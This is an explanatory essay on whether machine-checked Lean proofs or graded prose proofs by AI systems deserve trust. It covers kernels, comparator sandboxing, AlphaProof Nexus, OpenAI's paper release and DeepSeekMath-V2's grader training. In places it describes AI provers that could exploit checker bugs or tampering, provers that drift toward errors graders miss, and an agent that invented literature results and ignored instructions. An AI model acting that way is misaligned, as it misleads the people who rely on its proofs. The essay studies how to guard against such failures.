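# Machine-checked formal proofs and natural-language AI proofs as grounds for trust

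## Formal and natural-language proofs, and what checking each involves

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from things already accepted. Mathematicians write nearly all proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols. Such a *natural-language proof*, also called an informal proof, counts as correct when competent readers have checked it and found no errors. A *formal proof* is written in a precise logical language, and a computer program checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

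AI systems now write both formal and natural-language proofs in large numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, all from one unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of them included some code for Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and the rest were entirely in prose.

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each is either an *axiom*, which is accepted without proof, or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls this definition and adds that he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written strictly this way. In 1962, John McCarthy proposed leaving the tedious work to a computer, using a single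 small program that could check any proof. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, trace the development from McCarthy's proposal through Automath (1967) and LCF (1972) to Coq, since renamed Rocq, and Lean.

Software of this kind is called a *proof assistant*. Several are in wide use, and every theorem on a well-known list of 100 now has a formal proof in at least one of them. The running tally in *Formalizing 100 Theorems* is 95 each for HOL Light and Isabelle and 83 for Lean. Most mathematicians choose Lean, and most AI-written formal proofs discussed below are in it.

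### One fact, proved twice

Here is a natural-language proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2l for some whole numbers k and l. So a + b = 2k + 2l = 2(k + l), which is even.

The official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses the same fact as an exercise in formal proof. A short version along the same lines looks like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ half, n = 2 * half

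theorem sum_is_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hb
  exists k + l
  rw [hk, hl, Nat.mul_add]
```

Line by line:

- `def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := …` defines evenness. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` marks the result as a proposition, and `∃` reads "there exists". So n is even if it is twice some natural number, here called `half`.
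- `theorem sum_is_even …` names the theorem, introduces the numbers a and b, lists the two hypotheses under the labels `ha` and `hb`, and gives the conclusion after the last colon before `:=`. The proof starts after `:=`, and the word `by` announces that it comes as a series of commands.
- `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` unpacks the hypothesis that a is even. Some number is half of a; the line names it `k` and labels the equation a = 2k as `hk`.
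- `obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hb` does the same for b, with a fresh name, `l`.
- `exists k + l` supplies the number that is to be half of a + b. It remains to show that a + b really is twice that number.
- `rw [hk, hl, Nat.mul_add]` does this by rewriting. The two labelled equations turn a + b into 2k + 2l. A library theorem, `Nat.mul_add`, which states that x(y + z) = xy + xz, turns 2(k + l) into the same thing, and the proof is complete.

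The definition and the theorem line, up to `:=`, make up the *statement*. Everything after that is the proof. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters. He makes practical exceptions for proofs that someone must later maintain and proofs so large that the checker runs out of memory. A statement by itself establishes nothing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, points out that anyone can define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5.

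The command `rw` in the example is a *tactic*, a helper program that fills in small steps. Tactics can have bugs, but users don't need to trust them, because the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects the finished proof, checks whatever they produce. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. So a faulty tactic or AI system should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

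Lean has a placeholder for an unproved step, the word `sorry`. If `sorry` replaces the last line of the example, the file still compiles, with a warning. As the Lean reference manual explains, Lean records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms sum_is_even` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including any that came in through an earlier theorem. The editor shows blue tick marks beside a finished theorem even when something it depends on contains a `sorry`, so the marks alone don't show that the proof is complete. For an ordinary proof, the command should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms: `propext` (propositions that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets an author treat equivalent objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (which picks an element from anything known to be non-empty).

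The theorem `Nat.mul_add` comes with Lean itself, but for most mathematics authors use *Mathlib*, Lean's main library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Human reviewers check the statements and judge the quality of the proofs in each contribution, a process Clason and colleagues call slow. A newer library, Tau Ceti, builds on Mathlib and grows much faster because AI agents review its contributions, using rubrics that people wrote.

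Translating research mathematics into Lean by hand is hard work. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems can now do the translating, which is called *autoformalization*. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have verified their own papers with its help, though he had only about ten hours of class time in Lean.

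### Checking a proof by reading it

A mathematician who writes a natural-language proof is the first to check it. If the proof goes to a journal, an editor asks one or more specialists in the area to referee it. After publication, people who build on the theorem test it again, since a false result tends eventually to conflict with something else. Mathematicians have long argued over how much trust in proofs depends on this social process. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) dates one framing of the debate to 1979, when proofs by computer had begun to shift trust from human reading to machine checking.

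Referees sometimes cannot determine whether a proof is correct. Hales began formalizing his Kepler proof after difficulties in ordinary review, some of which, according to *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), came from the proof's extensive use of computation. A larger difficulty now is that AI systems produce results faster than human referees can read them. Developers and contest organizers have therefore turned to AI *graders*, models that read a natural-language proof and judge whether it is correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) aimed to measure how well AI systems do this. It places evidence on a "trust spectrum" that runs from numerical spot checks through computer algebra to a Lean proof at the top. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, states more directly that a model's score or critique does not have the same evidential standing as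 a proof assistant's check.

Prose proofs are feasible to read because they skip most of the steps. The even-numbers proof never mentions the law that turns 2k + 2l into 2(k + l), and a reader who had to approve every use of that law in a hundred-page paper would soon lose track of the argument. The proof keeps the main idea, which is to halve each number and add the halves. Anyone translating it into Lean has to restore the missing steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which deals with proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, treats filling those gaps without changing the argument as a main obstacle. A prose theorem may also omit an assumption, such as that a set is non-empty. *AIProver* (2026) notes that an AI system that guesses the omitted condition wrongly gets no signal of its mistake.

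A step that the author skipped is also a step that perhaps nobody checked. Consider this proof:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2k for some whole number k. So a + b = 4k, and the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of four.

It reads as smoothly as the correct one, but its conclusion is false, since 2 + 4 = 6. The mistake is using k for both halves, which assumes without saying so that a and b are equal. In Lean, unpacking the hypothesis about b yields a new number, `l`, and the kernel rejects a proof that replaces `l` with `k` without justification.

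Errors in research papers can be just as small. *ProofStudio* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its October release because one sign error had invalidated an argument and two proofs that depended on it. None of the three manuscripts had come with Lean code.

### What has to hold before either kind justifies belief

A formal proof justifies belief only if its statement means what people intended, its code proves that statement from accepted axioms, and the checker works.

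No program can settle whether the statement means what people intended. In the short theorem above, `Nat` contains no negative numbers, so the Lean version does not cover −2 + −4, although the prose version does. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less text than the proof, but people still get it wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of 26 Lean files that the site had presented as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove.

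A computer can check whether the code proves the statement, but the code's author can tamper with that check. Lean lets users redefine familiar notation, add false axioms, and run arbitrary code on the machine that builds the proof. The Lean manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called *comparator*. A person writes a trusted file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system submits a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, then checks that the two statements and all the definitions they use match, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

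The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. But everyone uses the same kernel, which Clason and colleagues describe as moving trust from each individual proof to shared infrastructure that its users have examined for years. Comparator can also run several kernels written by different people, so a bug in one is not enough to let a false theorem through. Even then, users must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that no single fault affects all the kernels at once. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean.

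A natural-language proof justifies belief if its reader understood the claim, checked every step, and was neither mistaken nor misled. Understanding the claim is often easier than in Lean, because it is written in the reader's own language. Checking every step is hard, because the reader must also check the steps the author left out and stay careful through the whole paper. Taylor describes papers in his field, partial differential equations, that run to more than a hundred pages and divide into five or six nearly separate parts, which must all fit together at the end. A reader can also make the same mistake as the author, for example by accepting the multiple-of-four proof. And an AI system trained to win a grader's approval may learn to write proofs that graders pass, whether or not they are correct.

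Someone who cannot follow the mathematics can check a formal proof by running Lean, or by asking any stranger with a large enough computer to run it, and should get the same result each time. They need an expert only to judge what the statement means. For a natural-language proof, they need an expert or a grader to check everything, and a second opinion requires reading the whole proof again.

People disagree about what should justify believing an AI system's proof. Some, including Hales, rely on a machine-checked proof whose formal statement people have read, because then nobody has to trust the author. Others would accept a natural-language proof that capable graders, human or AI, have read closely and passed, since most mathematics has no formal version to check. Still others think belief should rest on human understanding. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026)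 gives a reason for this view when it warns that AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written but lack the insight that human authors tend to supply.

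## The case for relying on a machine check

Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from a careful mathematician, a liar or a lucky guess. People who favor relying on machine-checked proofs argue that formal proofs let theorems be checked in roughly the same way, without trusting the source. Finding a proof may take a model far more capable than its users, but checking it takes only a program that follows rules.

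Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Hales are two of those people. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came to the question as an onlooker in November 2026, when he had to decide whether to believe an AI proof that came with no readable paper.

### Why the author's honesty stops mattering

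In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that "to trust a result proved with Lean, you need to trust only the kernel". The kernel receives a statement and a proof, but no information about the author. A human referee may read a famous specialist's proof more charitably than a stranger's, or an AI system's more harshly, and either habit can lead to a mistake.

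Anyone can also repeat the check. De Moura describes a Lean proof as data that people can export and run through different checkers. Someone who distrusts all the existing checkers can write another and submit it to the public collection that Lean (2026) describes. So a sceptic doesn't have to trust whoever ran the first check, who may well work for the company that built the AI system.

Because the check covers every step, it can expose gaps that attentive people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT drafted the proof, and the human authors formalized it with Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic. The draft relied on a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but did not. The authors noticed the error only after the formal proof was finished, and it confused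 them because a flawed proof should not have passed the check. When they translated the Lean code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked.

A program also checks the last line as carefully as the first. Hales mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced by Anthropic in September, for which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 days to read it, and their attention would probably flag before the end. A human reader may also accept "it is well known that" in place of a missing step, but in Lean the author has to supply a proof, cite one, or leave a visible `sorry` or axiom.

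If all this holds, the author's honesty no longer matters. A dishonest author can submit a bad proof, which the kernel rejects, or a valid one, which is valid whatever the author's motives. Greater ability doesn't help the author deceive anyone either, as long as the kernel works, because no valid proof can derive a false statement from true axioms. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes an AI system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers, similarly concludes that a proof discovered by AI is exactly the case where formalization, rather than prose, guarantees correctness.

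People still have to check the statement, but even a theorem with a long proof can have a short statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that most people could never audit.

De Moura has applied this reasoning to Lean itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of the kernels that now ship with Lean and a proof that this kernel is consistent. An expert supervised the work closely, but nobody has to rely on that supervision to trust the proof, because Lean's official kernel checked it.

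A machine check makes an untrusted author safe to use only for proving stated theorems. The Lean code that comes with a result, which Aaronson (2026) calls a certificate in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is no evidence for the author's next claim or for its advice on anything else. The argument also fails if the kernel has a bug that the author can find, and more capable authors are better at finding bugs. Aaronson concedes that until people fix Lean's remaining problems, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove something false. He saw no sign of this in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a few hours old, and bet that it would stand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code the next day.

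Aaronson wrote that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, and the way the check works is a better reason to trust a certificate. The retractions presumably include the three OpenAI manuscripts that a single sign error invalidated. About 55% of the papers in that release had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, a single error would more likely than not have occurred among them. People also tend to find errors by reading, and few people read Lean code. And a paper can come with Lean code that nobody has properly tested. The Xena Project pointed out in mid-November that nobody had yet run the necessary tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

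### The check as a filter on open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs directly in Lean. They built it because AI-written prose proofs can contain subtle errors and so need expert review, which is expensive. They tried the system on several hundred open problems.

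The system starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should go. Markers show which parts of the file it may edit. In the basic version, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the proof and Lean compiles it. If compilation fails, the model reads Lean's error message and tries again. Several copies work independently until one completes the proof.

The full version, which the researchers used for their main runs, can also send subgoals to AlphaProof, an olympiad-level Lean prover. Copies of the system share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can be used to check whether a proof is finished, but not whether an unfinished one is promising, so a cheaper model ranks the proofs in the pool. A ranking error can waste effort, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. Before the system returns a proof, a separate tool, SafeVerify, runs checks much like comparator's.

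The first set of problems came from an online catalogue of more than 1,200 questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. By early February 2026, an open-source project had produced 353 Lean statements from the catalogue, and the researchers ran the full version on all of them. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, including two questions from 1970. Two of the nine were variants of the catalogue's main problems. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement captured the original question, but they did not have to look for errors in the other 344 attempted proofs.

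In a sample of failures that the researchers examined, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in a slightly different form, and left that lemma unproved. It kept doing this even when told not to. In other attempts it left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results in the literature, but the researchers found that it had made them up. A hurried reader might have accepted either move in a prose proof, but in Lean each left a `sorry`, so the attempt did not count.

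The second set came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini chose 500 open conjectures and translated them into Lean, but a software upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures for which human reviewers confirmed that the translation was right and that there was no earlier proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later study of the same 492 conjectures, describes the risk of mistranslation as relatively low because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. Formal statements in more abstract areas would need more careful reading.

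Even among the Erdős problems, Lean accepted proofs of statements nobody had meant to pose. Problems 125 and 741(i) concern the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish a lower density, an upper density and a natural density, which exists only when the share settles. The original wording did not specify which density was intended. The agent first found proofs for natural density. People then amended one problem to lower density and the other to upper density, and the agent solved both again. Tsoukalas and colleagues count this in the system's favour, as a way of detecting faulty formal statements. That seems fair, though someone still had to notice that the first proofs were of the wrong statements.

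The nine Erdős solutions cost a few hundred dollars each in computing. When the researchers later ran the basic version on the same nine problems, it also solved all of them, but cost more on the hardest. These figures exclude unsuccessful runs, and the researchers say that finding the tractable problems was also a significant expense.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later test, gave each of five models $300 per problem for 68 open Erdős problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so each solution from the best model cost about $10,000, counting its failed attempts. The test accepted only formal proofs, of either the conjecture or its negation. The alternative was to choose problems whose answer is an object that a program can test, such as a graph. *FrontierMath Erdős* rejects this because most open problems ask for a proof of a general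 statement, and even the testable ones produce false positives and false negatives.

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe formal verification as a filter for deciding which proofs merit human review. On this view, people still read proofs, but only those that have passed the formal check.

### A result that experts read and comparator passed

In August 2026 a result about prime numbers went through both kinds of checking. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero, describe how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for this purpose lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s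 AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed at the time that the result brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer.

Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who set Claude the task, is not a mathematician. His later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". The argument for machine checking is about users like him, since he presumably could not have judged the proof himself.

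Claude first checked its own work. Thirteen of its roughly 60 subagents validated the arguments, and the subagents ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros. These checks give an outsider little reason to trust the proof, because the same model wrote and reviewed it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the paper and wrote a shorter note for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, specialists in the area, examined it at short notice. Meanwhile, Claude worked with Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, to produce a Lean version, which passed comparator.

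The comparator run showed that the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from the permitted axioms with no step missing. This was useful because Alpöge and Furman worked for the company whose model had written the proof, and Conrey and Goldston had little time. Anyone can repeat the run without relying on any of the four.

The readers also explained that Claude had reached the result by combining a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work on using an older set of techniques without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The main new step was to handle the zeros on the critical line and the zeros off it together. A Lean file can contain that step without showing that it is the important one.

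Comparator does not check whether a paper credits earlier work, either. Anthropic's first post, on August 10, did not mention Aryan, a mathematician whose work came early in that recent line of research. Anthropic updated the post three days later, when Claude revised the paper to make the proof clearer and add historical context. The new version credits Aryan. The proof passed both kinds of checking, so this case doesn't show which is more likely to catch an error.

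### What the position concedes

A machine check shows that a statement follows from axioms, and Hales offers some reassurance about the axioms. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large sets. Mathematicians who accept set theory therefore need to accept little more.

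Even when Lean correctly accepts a proof, the statement proved may not be the one people wanted. Problem 57 on mathematician Ben Green's well-known list asks whether two families of functions coincide. AlphaProof Nexus solved it correctly for real-valued functions, but only Green could tell the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical work then turned up a possible counterexample to the complex version. The researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent correctly proved that it was a counterexample.

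A check also doesn't show how interesting a theorem is. After DeepMind shared its proofs of the two Erdős questions from 1970, it emerged that a minor adjustment to a construction in the original paper would have answered both. The answers were worth having, since several mathematicians had worked on the questions over the years, but they were easier to find than 56 years without a solution would suggest.

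The largest concession is that a proof can pass a machine check before mathematicians understand it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain its ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. How much this matters depends on what a person wants from a proof. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can use it the day its proof passes the check. Hales puts reliability first, so a checked proof already gives him most of what he values. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still has nearly all the work to do.

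## The case for relying on graded natural-language proofs

Supporters of graded natural-language proofs would judge AI proofs much as mathematicians already judge each other's. If capable readers, human or AI, search a proof carefully and find no errors, it deserves some trust, and how much depends on how often such readers miss errors.

### OpenAI's October release

The papers that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026 show how much people would have to set aside if they waited for formal proofs. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average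 result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert those three hours to between $100 and $1,000, and stress that this is a rough estimate. By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes test directly. Most of the others are general arguments that somebody has to read or formalize.

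Accounts of the release give different totals, mainly because they count different things. The figure of 722 is the number of papers, and one problem can have several papers. For instance, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 73 papers in 40 groups for theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 results, which Torres repeats, dates from six weeks later and is probably a slightly different count of the 372 groups.

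The Lean figures also differ. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but it also gives a figure of around 45% of papers, which is about 325. Both can be right if the code for one theorem sometimes accompanies two papers. Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% with a complete Lean certificate may be lower because it is a month older and OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs. Some of the Lean code doesn't state its paper's main theorem, so these figures are upper limits on how many main theorems Lean has confirmed.

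OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that the company had helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The notes to the October release warn that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". The three withdrawn papers were among the results without formal proofs.

### What prose offers

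A prose proof can deal with any subject mathematicians can write about, but a formal proof first needs formal definitions, many of which Mathlib still lacks. The Xena Project gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, where one recent attempt just to state it in Lean relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A reader who knows the field can start checking a prose proof straight away, without wondering whether one of those lines is wrong. This advantage is shrinking, though, because AI systems now write definitions as well as proofs.

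A natural-language proof also states its theorem in the field's usual terms, so nobody has to check a translation into formal language. But ordinary wording can be ambiguous, as in the two Erdős problems about density, and a grader may choose the wrong reading without noticing, just as a formalizer may.

A specialist can also learn a method from a good natural-language proof and try it on other problems, provided the proof is short enough to read. Levent Alpöge released the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code because, Torres reports, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

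Readers can find errors quickly when a proof is open to anyone. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Nobody had to translate the draft into Lean first. The episode is good evidence that AI readers are fast, but weak evidence of how many errors they miss.

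In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman borrows a description of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. He regards Lean as a mechanized sceptic and finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human one. An AI grader is arguably closer to the human sceptic, since it can explain why an idea fails and the prover can respond by revising the proof.

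### How DeepSeekMath-V2 writes and grades proofs

The October model is closed to outsiders, and OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented its method much more fully. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes contest proofs in prose and grades them itself. The work responds to a weakness in earlier models trained with rewards for correct final answers, which still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

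The researchers trained the grader first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score, so if it gives 0.5 to a fundamentally flawed proof, its reward is 0.5.

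A grader can earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly, even if it invents the faults it lists. So the experts also rated the grader's reports, and the researchers used these ratings to train another model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's new reward is its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. After this change, the average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because the meta-verifier that gave these ratings was also used to calculate the reward.

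Next came the prover, the model that writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore had it write a self-evaluation after each proof, and rewarded both:

> reward = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-evaluation)

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the grader's score, and the quality is the meta-verifier's rating. With a perfect rating, the rewards are as follows.

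| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that cannot repair a fault does better to admit it, and one that can repair it does better still.

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and grades each 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its grading reports, preferring reports that found faults. It writes a revised proof from each pair. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 gradings.

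Human experts then marked the best proofs and judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human entrant. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 gradings, and on the others the model had usually identified real faults in its own work. This is the paper's best evidence that an AI grader can tell good proofs from bad, though it comes from only 24 contest problems. Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, but they used their own grader, which favours their model because it was trained to score well on it.

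Shao and colleagues write that compiling a formal proof guarantees its correctness, and they don't argue that such a grader is better than a proof assistant. They expect progress with prose proofs to help AI systems find formal ones.

### Human graders at the Olympiad

The Olympiad has the most established method for grading proofs by hand. Contestants answer six problems worth seven points each, and Scientific American describes the answers as written proofs that run to pages. Official markers, called coordinators, follow a marking scheme for each problem that sets how many points partial progress earns.

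In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model write prose proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former Olympiad medallists independently graded each of the OpenAI model's proofs, then had to agree on the score. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the model solved the first five problems and earned 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, but it published the solutions, so anyone could regrade them. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the Google model's proofs by the criteria they use for students, and it also earned 35 points. Google had given its model extra thinking time, good solutions to past problems and some general tips, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

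These scores deserve a good deal of trust because the proofs were short, several people read them, and the markers already knew how to solve the problems. Research proofs are rarely checked under such conditions. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that without expert review it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct. Even there, the specialists had their own solutions for comparison. Someone reading a claimed solution to an open problem in the October papers usually has no other solution to compare it with.

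### What an error rate says about one proof

Researchers can measure a grader's reliability by giving it proofs that experts have already judged and recording its *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong proofs that it passes. Users can then use this rate to help decide how much to trust a verdict, while most journals can't offer a comparable figure for their referees.

But users need to know the chance that an accepted proof is wrong, which also depends on the share of submitted proofs that are wrong. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and a model submits 4,000 proofs. If half are correct, the grader passes 1,800 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so about one accepted proof in 19 is wrong. If only 400 are correct, it passes 360 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. The second case may be closer to research on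 hard open problems, since OpenAI's model produced results for only about 9% of the problems it tried.

A second grading would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the second case, a second grader with the same error rates would leave 324 correct proofs and nine wrong ones. But if it missed the same faults as the first, all 180 wrong proofs could pass again. DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 gradings all come from one model, so they work well against faults the model detects some of the time but not against a kind of fault it never detects.

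Errors also spread when papers depend on one another. One October paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release that no one had yet confirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

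### When a model trains against its grader

In DeepSeek's scheme, a wrong proof that the grader scores as 1 earns the prover the full reward, just as a correct proof does. Critics of grading argue that because training reinforces whatever scores highly, a prover may drift towards mistakes the grader tends to overlook, such as using one letter for two different numbers. A false acceptance rate measured before training may then be far below the rate afterwards, because training has favoured errors the grader misses. Lean users face a similar risk from kernel bugs, but a kernel applies fixed rules, and a grader's judgement can go wrong in many more ways.

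The usual reply is that developers can retrain the grader as the prover improves. Shao and colleagues did this in several rounds. For each new proof, the grader wrote many reports, and the meta-verifier checked any faults they listed, deciding by majority vote over several attempts. If enough of the lowest-scoring reports held up, the proof was labelled with that score. If no report identified a real fault, the proof was labelled 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to human experts, then trained the next grader on the labelled proofs. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

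Retraining of this kind teaches the grader to catch more reliably the faults it already catches occasionally, because at least one of many reports is likely to mention them. If no report mentions a fault, the flawed proof gets the label 1, and the next grader learns that it is correct. More rounds can entrench this mistake. It has to be caught from outside the loop, for example by a human expert, a model with different training or a proof assistant.

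Audits can supply that outside check. If experts read 100 accepted proofs chosen at random and find no errors, the true share of wrong ones is probably below 3%, assuming the experts miss nothing. The sample has to come from the kind of problem people want solved, since a good record on Olympiad problems is weak evidence of reliability in algebraic geometry. The experts also need a new sample each time developers retrain the prover, because the new version may have learned to make errors that the old one never made.

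## The case for relying on human understanding

A kernel's acceptance of a proof or a high score from a grader can give people good reason to think the proof is correct, but it doesn't show them why the theorem is true. Some mathematicians and computer scientists hold that people know a theorem only when someone has understood why it is true. On this view, anyone who believes a theorem because software accepted its proof is relying on authority. The idea is much older than AI-written proofs, and its best-known statements date from 1979 and 1994.

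### Proofs as messages

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) attacked program verification, which uses formal logic to prove that software does what it should. Supporters of verification hoped to make programs as trustworthy as theorems. De Millo and colleagues replied that these supporters had misunderstood why people trust theorems.

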